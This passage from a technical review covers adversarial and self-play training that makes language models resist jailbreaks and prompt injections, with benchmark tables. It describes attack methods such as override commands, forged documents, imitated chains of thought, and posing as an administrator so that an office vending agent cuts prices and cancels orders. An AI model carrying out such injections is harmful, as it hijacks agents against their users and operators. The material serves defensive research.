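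$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where ℛ_diff is the average worst-case loss over the generator's prompts. The proof is short. For a given reply, a loss between −*M* and *M* can have averages under two distributions that differ by at most 2*M* times the distance between them. Averaging over all harmful replies gives the bound. If *M* is 10 and ε is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 2.

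The theorem assumes that the generator is accurate, but Hu and colleagues do not measure ε. If ε is close to 1, the bound is almost useless, because two averages between −*M* and *M* can never differ by more than 2*M*. The bound applies to the generator's full output, whereas the actual training set contained only 16 prompts per goal, chosen for effectiveness rather than at random. Even if the average risk is low, an attacker could search for the rare prompts that still work.

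The experiments are a better reason to take the method seriously. The success rate of generated prompts against Llama 3 8B fell from 54% to 22% as the number of different training prompts per goal rose from 1 to 16. The results below are for a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, on 100 harmful goals. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | Suffix search | Rewriting by another model | Random alterations | Repeated direct requests | Generated prompts | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
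|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| Embedding search around fixed prompts | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54% |
| Mixture of text and embedding attacks | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 39% |
| Generated prompts with embedding search | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46% |

In the column for at least one attack, Hu and colleagues' method does far better than the mixture, at 18% against 75%, because it better resists the generated prompts, the attack that most resembles the training data. The two methods are about level on the other four attacks, which together broke at most 8% of the goals for Hu and colleagues' method and 7% for the mixture (the sums of the four rates). On Llama 3 8B, the mixture did slightly better against suffix search, which broke 4% of goals compared with 8% for Hu and colleagues' method, and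 against rewriting, which broke 3% compared with 8%.

The generated prompts still expose a real weakness, since they broke every other defence in the study on most goals. It is unclear whether training on them protects against natural wording from other sources. None of the five attacks directly tests translation or the past-tense rewording that helped to motivate the method.

### Text attacks, embedding attacks and mixtures

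Training attacks can be discrete (real text) or continuous (shifts in the numbers inside the model). Continuous adversarial training usually shifts the embeddings of the prompt. A related method, latent adversarial training, shifts the activations in later layers.

Continuous search uses less compute in large part because each attack needs fewer runs of the model. R2D2's suffix search runs the model forwards 2,565 times and backwards five times per attack, about 128 times as many runs as Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding search, which needs ten in each direction. The perturbations themselves also seem to make the training work. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a small model, Gemma, without any attacks, it became no more robust.

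No user can type an embedding attack, so it is not obvious why training on them should help against text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation for a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from *N* examples in its prompt. The attacker can change the last *m* examples, each by at most ρ. After training with embedding shifts of size up to *r*, the model's error under attack satisfies

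$$\mathcal{R}\le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+m\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+r^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given matrix, a larger *r* lowers the first term, so training against shifts inside the model gives a better guarantee against changes to its input. But training also determines the matrix, and the constant term remains for any *r*. The proof also minimises a simpler upper bound on the training loss instead of the loss itself. The proof makes transfer from embeddings to text more plausible, but it doesn't predict how large the transfer will be in a real language model.

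In Fu and Wang's tests on six real models, continuous adversarial training reduced the success rate of suffix search against Mistral 7B from 75% to 7%. However, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred Mistral's answers to those of an older reference model also fell, from 91% to 16%. Adding a penalty for uneven singular values raised this share to 29% for Mistral and from 37% to 65% for Vicuna 7B, but lowered it from 46% to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B.

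Multiple-choice exams can miss such damage. In Hu and colleagues' tests, embedding training barely changed Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but cut the share of XSTest requests the model answered from 66% to 46%. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that developers usually run these exams without the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation. Without it, a model can score well even if it refuses most requests from real users.

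In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues combine the two kinds of attack. Half of their training batches start from harmful requests that a language model has paraphrased with one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the other half start from plain requests. In both halves, the training program then searches the embeddings around the text. The paraphrases move the starting point of that search to a different part of the input space.

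The table gives their results for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful goals. The column for at least one attack covers seven types of attack, including direct requests.

| Training attacks | Paraphrases | Suffix search | Rewriting by another model | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
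| Embedding shifts | 25.0% | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Paraphrases with embedding shifts | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| The same, with some suffixes | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

Training on one kind of text attack gave strong protection against that kind but much weaker protection against others. R2D2 stopped every suffix attack, but paraphrases succeeded on 65% of goals. Training on paraphrases left 55% of goals vulnerable to suffix attacks. Combining paraphrases with embedding shifts protected against both suffixes and paraphrases fairly well, for about $11. It also worked better than alternating between the two, which left 22.5% of goals vulnerable to at least one attack.

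Adding suffixes to the mixture lowered that figure from 15% to 7.5%, a difference of only three goals out of 40. It also required about seven times as much compute for training and increased over-refusal. Even the basic mixture did not keep over-refusal low on every model. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 98% to 40%.

These rates are hard to compare across papers. Attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of goals in Dékány and colleagues' tests but 40% in Xhonneux and colleagues', although both used 40 goals from HarmBench. The share of goals on which at least one attack succeeds also depends on which attacks the testers include. Dékány and colleagues report 15% for Llama 3 8B trained on the mixture with suffixes, while Hu and colleagues report 77% for the same model because their set of attacks included the generated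 prompts.

Attacks generated during training can also protect a model better than attacks prepared in advance. Dékány and colleagues normally generate new attacks against the model as it changes during training. When they instead prepared all the attacks in advance against the original Llama 3 8B, the share of goals for which at least one test attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%.

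## Ordering the training attacks by difficulty

Several studies report large gains from curricula that start with weak attacks, but most of them also changed other parts of the training. Those that isolated the effect of order found smaller or less consistent effects.

### One lesson for each attack strength

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, started with weak attacks to prevent the overfitting they had seen in Mądry and colleagues' method. When they trained a network on seven-step attacks from the start, its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at about 45% and then fell, although its accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They therefore made the attacks harder in stages, with the number of steps in the gradient search as the measure of strength:

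1. The network trains on unaltered images, which count as strength 0.
2. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the program attacks a set of validation images at every strength up to the current one. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of these attacks.
3. When this accuracy has not risen for 10 epochs, the program restores the best version of the network and starts the next lesson, which adds one search step.
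4. Training ends after the lesson with the strongest attack, which had seven steps for CIFAR-10 and ten for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

This basic version saved training time but did not make the networks more robust, partly because they forgot earlier lessons. One network trained on SVHN classified almost every image correctly under six-step attacks after lesson 7, but fewer than 10% after lesson 9. Six-step attacks take larger steps than nine-step attacks, so they alter an image differently, and a network can resist nine-step attacks while failing against six-step ones.

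To prevent forgetting, Cai and colleagues mixed all the strengths introduced so far into every batch. At lesson *l*, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l}\alpha_i\sum_{(x,y)}L(\theta,\,A_i(x),\,y),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1}{l+1}$$

where *Aᵢ*(*x*) is the image *x* after an *i*-step attack and αᵢ is the weight of that strength. At lesson 3, a batch of 64 images would contain 16 at each of the strengths 0 to 3. On SVHN, mixing raised one network's accuracy under all strengths up to ten from 11% to 79%.

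### The effect of rounding

Cai and colleagues combined the curriculum and the mixing with one more change. They measured the share of test images that a network classified correctly under every attack they tried, including searches of up to 100 steps. Their best reported results were 69.27% on CIFAR-10 and 75.66% on SVHN, compared with 46.18% and 40.38% for Mądry and colleagues' method.

The extra change was rounding each pixel to one of 16 levels before passing the image to the network. The gains depended on this rounding, as the results for one network on CIFAR-10 show.

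| Training | Accuracy without rounding | Accuracy with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-step attacks throughout | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Curriculum | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| All strengths mixed from the start | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Curriculum with mixing | 1.20% | 69.27% |

The network trained on the curriculum with mixing had the highest accuracy with rounding and the lowest without it. Even without rounding, it withstood all attacks of up to seven steps on 73% of images. It had learned to resist attacks of the strengths used in training, but attacks with more steps almost always succeeded.

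Cai and colleagues argue that rounding pixel values leaves the attacker few options. A change of at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale can move a rounded pixel only to a neighbouring level, so training on fairly weak attacks may cover most of the possible altered images.

But rounding could also have hidden attacks that still existed. A gradient attack follows the slope of the loss. With rounding, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the slope. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that others had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence. They did include attacks prepared on a substitute network, which don't need the target's gradients, but they list none designed specifically to defeat the rounding.

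A later comparison found much smaller gains. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) retrained a large network on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of search steps as training went on. The network correctly classified 46.06% of images under a 20-step search, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Under a search that maximises a different loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, it did worse than Mądry and colleagues' network, at 42.28% compared with 46.8%. Wang and colleagues did not attack the original networks, and their description of the method does not mention rounding, but their results suggest that increasing the number of steps is not enough to produce the gains reported in 2018.

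### Other rules for raising the difficulty

Wang and colleagues object to the number of steps as a measure of strength, because extra steps can overshoot and make an attack weaker. They instead measure how close the search has come to the strongest attack it can find nearby. If *x*⁰ is the original image, *xᵏ* the image after *k* steps, 𝒳 the set of permitted images, ε the limit on the change to each pixel, and ∇*L* the gradient of the loss at *xᵏ*, their first-order stationary condition is

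$$c(x^k)=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\langle x-x^k,\nabla L\rangle=\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\nabla L\rangle$$

The middle expression estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved to the best permitted point and the slope stayed the same. Suppose an image has a single pixel, the attack can change its brightness by up to 8 units, and the loss rises by 0.01 for each unit of brightness. Before the attack changes the pixel, *c* is 0.08. After the attack raises it by the full 8 units, *c* is 0, because no permitted change can raise the loss further.

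The training program stops the search on each image once *c* falls to a target, which starts high and declines in a straight line:

$$c_t=\max\!\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\,0\right)$$

Here *t* is the epoch and *T′* is the epoch at which the target reaches zero. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues started the target at 0.5 and reached zero at epoch 100 of 120, so the target was 0.25 at epoch 50.

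They chose this schedule after a simpler experiment that replaced the multi-step attacks in the first 20 epochs with one-step attacks. The final network was more robust, which suggested that strong attacks early in training were unnecessary and possibly harmful.

Friendly Adversarial Training makes attacks harder as the network improves, without a preset schedule. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stop the search for an attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or up to three steps later. They do this to avoid attacks that push an image so far into another category that the network can't learn to separate the two. At first a few steps are enough to cause an error, but the search needs more steps as the network improves. Something similar can happen when the attacker also learns, as the next section explains.

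The table gives the accuracy of large networks on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues took the first three rows from Wang and colleagues and added the other two.

| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step search | Carlini and Wagner's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search throughout | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Rising number of steps | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Stationary condition | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
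| Stopping soon after an error | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| The same, with training changes of up to 16 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

With the usual per-pixel limit of 8, stopping early mainly improved accuracy on unaltered images. The higher robustness in the last row came from training with a limit of 16, which also changes the attacks.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested two such rules with all other training settings fixed. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than the usual multi-step search. A network trained at constant strength scored 48.51%, compared with between 48.17% and 48.48% when the permitted change rose gradually over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Zhang and colleagues' early stopping raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.5% to about 86%, but lowered accuracy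 under AutoAttack to between 45.96% and 46.60%. This may be because training images that only just cross the boundary between categories are too weak to protect a network against AutoAttack, as *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) suggests of similar methods.

Pang and colleagues also found that slightly changing the weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. Mądry, Cai and Wang and their colleagues had each used a different value. The differences between pacing rules in the table are mostly smaller than this, so differences in other settings may explain some of them. Pang and colleagues did not test the stationary condition, so its advantage of about three points under the 20-step search remains unconfirmed.

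### What counts as difficult for a language model

Text attacks have no obvious measure of difficulty equivalent to a fixed number of gradient steps. A team could use the search budget, meaning the number of candidate prompts an automated attacker may try. The budget is easy to set, but a larger one doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Against one of the layered safeguards described earlier, the search that tried far fewer candidates succeeded more often. Conversation turns are also easy to count, but one well-written message may work better than a long, clumsy escalation.

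An attack's current success rate measures its difficulty for the model being trained. The team has to run each attack many times to estimate this rate, and repeat the measurement as training changes the model. A judge's rating takes less work, but it may not match the attack's difficulty for the model. Curri-DPO, an earlier curriculum for general helpfulness, used a judge to rank four replies to each prompt and treated pairs as easy when their quality differed greatly. Those ranks apply only within a prompt, so an "easy" pair for one prompt could be harder than a "hard" pair for another.

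Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, derive difficulty from the model's own replies. Their training data consist of harmful requests, each with a safe reply *y*⁺ and an unsafe reply *y*⁻. The model writes its own reply ŷ to each request, and the program compares the embeddings *e* of the three replies:

$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^+})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^-})$$

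A high *m* means the model's reply already resembles the safe one, so the pair is easy. A low or negative *m* means the reply is closer to the unsafe one.

Their method, Staged-Competence, sorts all the pairs by *m* and divides them into three equal buckets, with one training stage for each. Within a stage, training begins with the easiest pairs and gradually admits the rest. The share of the bucket available at step *t* of *T* is

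$$p(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2}$$

with a starting value *c*₀ of 0.01. Half of the bucket is available after a quarter of the stage, and about 71% after half of it.

Each update uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the safe reply more probable and the unsafe one less probable relative to a reference copy of the model. The reference limits how far the model drifts. The model trained in each stage becomes the reference for the next. Later stages do not reuse pairs from earlier buckets, whereas Cai and colleagues' mixed batches do.

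Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B after removing the models' existing safety training. On three benchmarks of harmful requests that differed from the training data, the average rate of harmful replies was 9.9%, compared with 23.5% after ordinary preference training. The average success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. These reductions, of 13.6 and 16.5 percentage points, are smaller than the 16% and 20% given in the earlier conference abstract of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. The newer averages cover three training runs for each model and method.

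Three of the five attacks searched for new prompts against each trained model, so the improvement wasn't limited to old prompts. However, those tests used only 40 harmful goals. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero, and MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

A developer who retrains a released model may benefit less from a curriculum. When Kumar and colleagues left the original safety training in place, ordinary preference training reduced harmful replies to between 0% and 6.7%. The curriculum's largest further reduction was from 6.7% to 3.8%, in a single run. The requests also came from general safety datasets rather than from attacks that had succeeded against the models, so the study tests curricula for safety training more directly than it tests adversarial retraining.

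### Does the order itself help?

Kumar and colleagues also trained versions with only some parts of their method. The table shows their results averaged over the three models. The last column covers two attacks, one that optimises suffixes and one that forces the model to begin with the opening of a harmful reply.

| Training | Harmful replies on unfamiliar requests | Success of the two jailbreaks |
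|---|---|---|
| Random order | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Gradually growing pool | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The difference between the top two rows, about 4 to 5 points, is the best measure of the effect of order alone. All five test results improved by more than the standard deviation between random-order runs for Llama and Yi, but none did for Qwen.

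The growing pool did better, but it changes how often the model trains on each pair as well as when. If the program draws pairs at random from the available pool and *c*₀ is close to zero, a pair at position *d*, from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), receives 2(1 − *d*) times the average number of draws. The easiest quarter of the pairs then supplies about 44% of the training examples and the hardest quarter about 6%. Some of the gain may therefore come from training less on hard pairs, which could include mislabelled ones, rather than from starting with easy ones.

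To isolate the effect of order, a team should train two copies of the same model on the same attacks, using each attack equally often. One copy follows the curriculum and the other receives the attacks in shuffled order. Both should also get the same number of updates, the same harmless examples and the same amount of compute. If the program generates attacks against the model during training, the two copies cannot receive identical prompts. The team can instead match the attack families, strengths and search budgets, then shuffle the sequence of strengths for the second copy. A third copy trained from hard to easy would show whether the direction matters.

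Kumar and colleagues' comparison of fixed and random order comes close to this test, but they do not report running the full staged method with shuffled difficulty scores, which would show how much of the 13.6 points depends on the ranking. Cai and colleagues' comparison with strengths mixed from the start is less exact, because it also changes how much training each strength receives. In the results above, the curriculum raised accuracy from 35% to 69% with rounding but lowered it from 34% to 1% without rounding. *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement* (2024) compares random, increasing and decreasing difficulty for adversarial images, but sorts the images only within small batches, not across all of training.

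Research on ordinary training suggests why a shuffled control matters. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) compared curricula with training sets that grew at the same pace but in random order. On standard benchmarks, the random versions did as well or better, which suggests that any benefit came from the changing size of the training set. Curricula did help when training time was short or the data contained errors. Both conditions could apply to retraining, since a team may be rushing out a fix and using machine-written attacks that contain errors.

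Controlled tests on language models have also given mixed results. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) describes a comparison of random, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training for mathematical reasoning, using the same data and budget. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), a code-generation study, random order matched or exceeded the curriculum's best score at three of five steps but was less stable. After one epoch of random-order training, all 15 programs the model wrote failed. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that reversing an easy-to-hard order lowered a small model's accuracy.

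Which order works better can even depend on when in training the test takes place. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) describes an experiment with algebra and combinatorics problems in which the better order changed during a single run. After about 65 training steps, the difference was no longer distinguishable from noise. A team comparing two orders should therefore test them at several points and report the length of training along with the result.

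None of these studies compares a curriculum with a shuffled order for retraining a language model on successful jailbreaks or prompt injections. A curriculum is reasonable to try there, but developers should not assume it will help.

### A schedule for ten attack families

The hypothetical company with the email assistant has ten attack families to train on. It runs 200 new attacks from each family against the current model, with the same search budget for every family, and ranks the families by success rate. The four families that succeed less than 20% of the time form level 1, the three with rates between 20% and 50% form level 2, and the three with higher rates form level 3.

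The company adapts Cai and colleagues' mixing rule by reserving half of every batch for ordinary tasks and harmless look-alikes, because the assistant has to keep doing its normal work. It divides the other half equally among the attack levels introduced so far. The original rule treats unaltered inputs as one more level, so their share of a batch would fall from a half in the first attack stage to a quarter in stage 3.

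| Stage | Harmless examples | Level 1 attacks | Level 2 attacks | Level 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | – | – |
| 2 | 48 | 24 | 24 | – |
| 3 | 48 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

**Promotion.** After every 100 updates, the company tests the model on 400 email scenarios. In each scenario, it tries one attack from every family introduced so far, using attacks reserved for these tests. A scenario counts as safe only if all the attacks fail. When the share of safe scenarios has not risen for five checks in a row, the company restores the best version of the model and moves to the next stage. It ignores rises of less than 2 percentage points, which is the standard error when the true share is 80%.

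Cai and colleagues' rule would also let a model advance to the next stage if it had stopped improving at a poor level, so the company adds a requirement that the model respond safely in at least 80% of scenarios. If the model levels off below that, the engineers examine the attacks and the training replies before they continue. Before stages 2 and 3, they also measure the untrained attack families again, because training on weak attacks may have changed which of those families are strongest.

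**Replay.** If each stage mixes the levels introduced so far in equal parts, the strongest attacks get little training. With three stages of equal length, level 1 would supply 61% of all attack examples and level 3 only 11%. The company therefore makes stage 3 three times as long as each of the others, which raises level 3's share to 20%. If an earlier attack family's success rate rises by more than 5 percentage points after a promotion, the company doubles that family's share of the attack examples until the rate comes back down. If the model completes noticeably fewer ordinary tasks, the company returns to the previous version and adds more harmless examples.

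As a control, the company trains another copy with the same attack families, search budgets, number of examples from each family and number of updates, but shuffles the attacks across the whole run. It trains both versions three times from different random seeds and compares them on the four validation families. If the shuffled copies do as well, the company drops the stages, because shuffling is simpler.

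## Retraining against an attacker that also learns

A trained attacker can replace a fixed schedule by making its attacks harder as the defender improves. In self-play training, a language model learns to write attacks while the defender learns to resist them, and the attacker gets a reward only when an attack works. Suppose a plain command to ignore earlier instructions works 60% of the time against an email assistant, and a forged company document works 40% of the time. The attacker will mostly write plain commands, so the assistant trains on many of them and learns to ignore them. Once they work only 5% of the time, forged documents bring more reward, so the attacker switches to them.

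Wallace and colleagues saw this pattern in small self-play runs at OpenAI. Early in training, the attacker made crude attempts to override instructions. Later, it imitated the defender's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which led the defender to treat the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. Each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, the attacker's success rate dipped, and the attacker then switched to another.

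### One round of self-play

OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, trained in rounds of seven steps. The example here is an agent that reads email.

1. The training program picks a task, a set of files and a defender. The user might want a summary of recent messages.
2. The program chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original email.
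3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. Only the final version counts.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The program inserts the attack into the email and lets the defender continue.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the injected instruction and finishing the user's task.
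7. Reinforcement learning updates both models, making rewarded behaviour more likely.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are not exact opposites. If the agent ignores the attack but abandons the summary, neither side succeeds, so the defender can't do well by refusing to read email.

Without the validity check, the attacker could win by changing things that no real attacker controls, such as how the search tool works. The check can also enforce a length limit or the normal format of a tool's output. For jailbreaks, it rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation or similar change, because the reply would give the user no new information.

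### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues built most of the scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. While an agent browses the web, reads a calendar or edits code, the program lets the attacker rewrite one tool result or a few unimportant files. In some scenarios the attack is an image, such as a receipt containing a malicious web address. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. It was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on other attacks.

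In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tested this with nine frozen defenders, models that did not learn during the run. Attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

Wallace and colleagues also compared three attackers as training partners for a smaller GPT-5 model. The first was a frozen model that followed written instructions. The second was also frozen but could try its attacks on the defender before submitting them. The third learned through self-play, and it produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out direct prompt injections. They show the difference in a graph but don't state its size. The comparison probably favours self-play, because five of their six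 benchmarks for direct injection come from OpenAI's own automated attackers. They acknowledge that such attacks are closer to the ones the training produces.

The comparison with people used scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). That group includes staff of the security company Gray Swan AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes. Wallace and colleagues report in their accompanying post that, on OpenAI's copy of the scenarios, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the human competitors. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it could not query the target, and much better when it could, so some of GPT-Red's advantage probably comes from testing its drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find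 kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents. It also achieved its other two goals: getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

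### GPT-5.6 on attacks outside its training

GPT-Red's training had ended before OpenAI used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 apparently faced an attacker that was no longer learning. Earlier versions of GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6's predecessors.

Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of attack out of GPT-5.6's training. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and excluded all of agentic coding, in which an agent uses many tools to work on software.

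| Test | What differed from training | Attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks, withheld datasets and agentic coding | Attack strength, tasks or a whole area | From just over 50% to 89% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Scenarios and goals | Over 96% |
| The human competitors' attacks | Scenarios and authors | 100%, after a person corrected one grading error |
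| Imitated chains of thought in direct injections | New attacks of this type | 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| New direct injections by GPT-Red | Test environments | 99.95% |

OpenAI made all of these measurements itself. The range in the first row shows that the training left substantial weaknesses, although errors in the labels and rewards may account for some of the failures. The perfect score against human attackers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it. OpenAI also tested for over-refusal and reports that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected, but the post gives no figures for either.

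OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to the model, adds little evidence of improvement. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, resisted every known injection in a test of connected services such as email, but an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had already achieved the same score. Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors, which fits with GPT-Red's limited training on jailbreaks. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive".

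TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's results still need independent testing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes much less favourable figures from outside OpenAI, based on a benchmark of indirect injections. At least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

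Sol's 20% doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's success rate of under 4% in the competition's scenarios, which is an average over single attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance within 15 attempts would mean about 1.5% per attempt. The lack of improvement over GPT-5.5 is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results, which show clear gains with each new model. The 20% figure and the comparison with GPT-5.5 appear to come from Anthropic, a competitor, so they aren't independent either. But they suggest that the gains from GPT-Red may depend heavily on which attacks the testers use.

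### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a single model play both attacker and defender. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, starts with a simple request, which is harmful half of the time. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look dangerous. As defender, it replies to the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge then labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

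If harm and refusal each count for one point, the defender's scores are:

| Rewritten request | Reply | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the opposite of the defender's total. It also gains a bonus for keeping the original request's intent and loses the same amount for changing it. Both roles receive a smaller reward for separating their reasoning from their answer. A defender that always refused would score the full 2 points if every request were harmful, but would average 1 if harmful and harmless requests were equally common.

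Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about a simpler version of the game:

$$\min_{a}\,\max_{d}\; V(a,d),\qquad V(a,d)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(p,q)\big]$$

Here *a* and *d* are the attacker's and defender's strategies. The attacker writes a prompt *p*, the defender replies with *q*, and *r* is a judge's score, which is negative for an unsafe reply. *V* is the average score for a given pair of strategies. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can improve its result by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt drew a negative score, the attacker could lower the average by switching to it, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

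The argument assumes that the attacker could switch to any prompt, and "safe" means only what the judge scores as safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The theorem is therefore a reason to train both the attacker and the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model will be safe.

To measure the effect of a changing opponent, Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by embedding similarity. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

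Self-play also improved the defender. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5 14B gave harmful replies to 74% before training, 51% after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 37% after self-play. The success rate of an automated attacker that planned over several turns fell less, from 76% to 66%.

### Separate models and replayed failures

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue that giving one model two opposing goals pulls its parameters in conflicting directions. Their method, *MAGIC*, instead uses separate attacker and defender models and trains them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. The attacker is first trained on examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, because an ordinary model often refused to write attacks.

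They also trained Qwen2.5 7B with parts of the method missing. The last column of the table covers the harmless requests in XSTest, the over-refusal test described earlier.

| Training | Harmful replies to disguised harmful requests | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Undisguised requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
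| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker without the initial lessons | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

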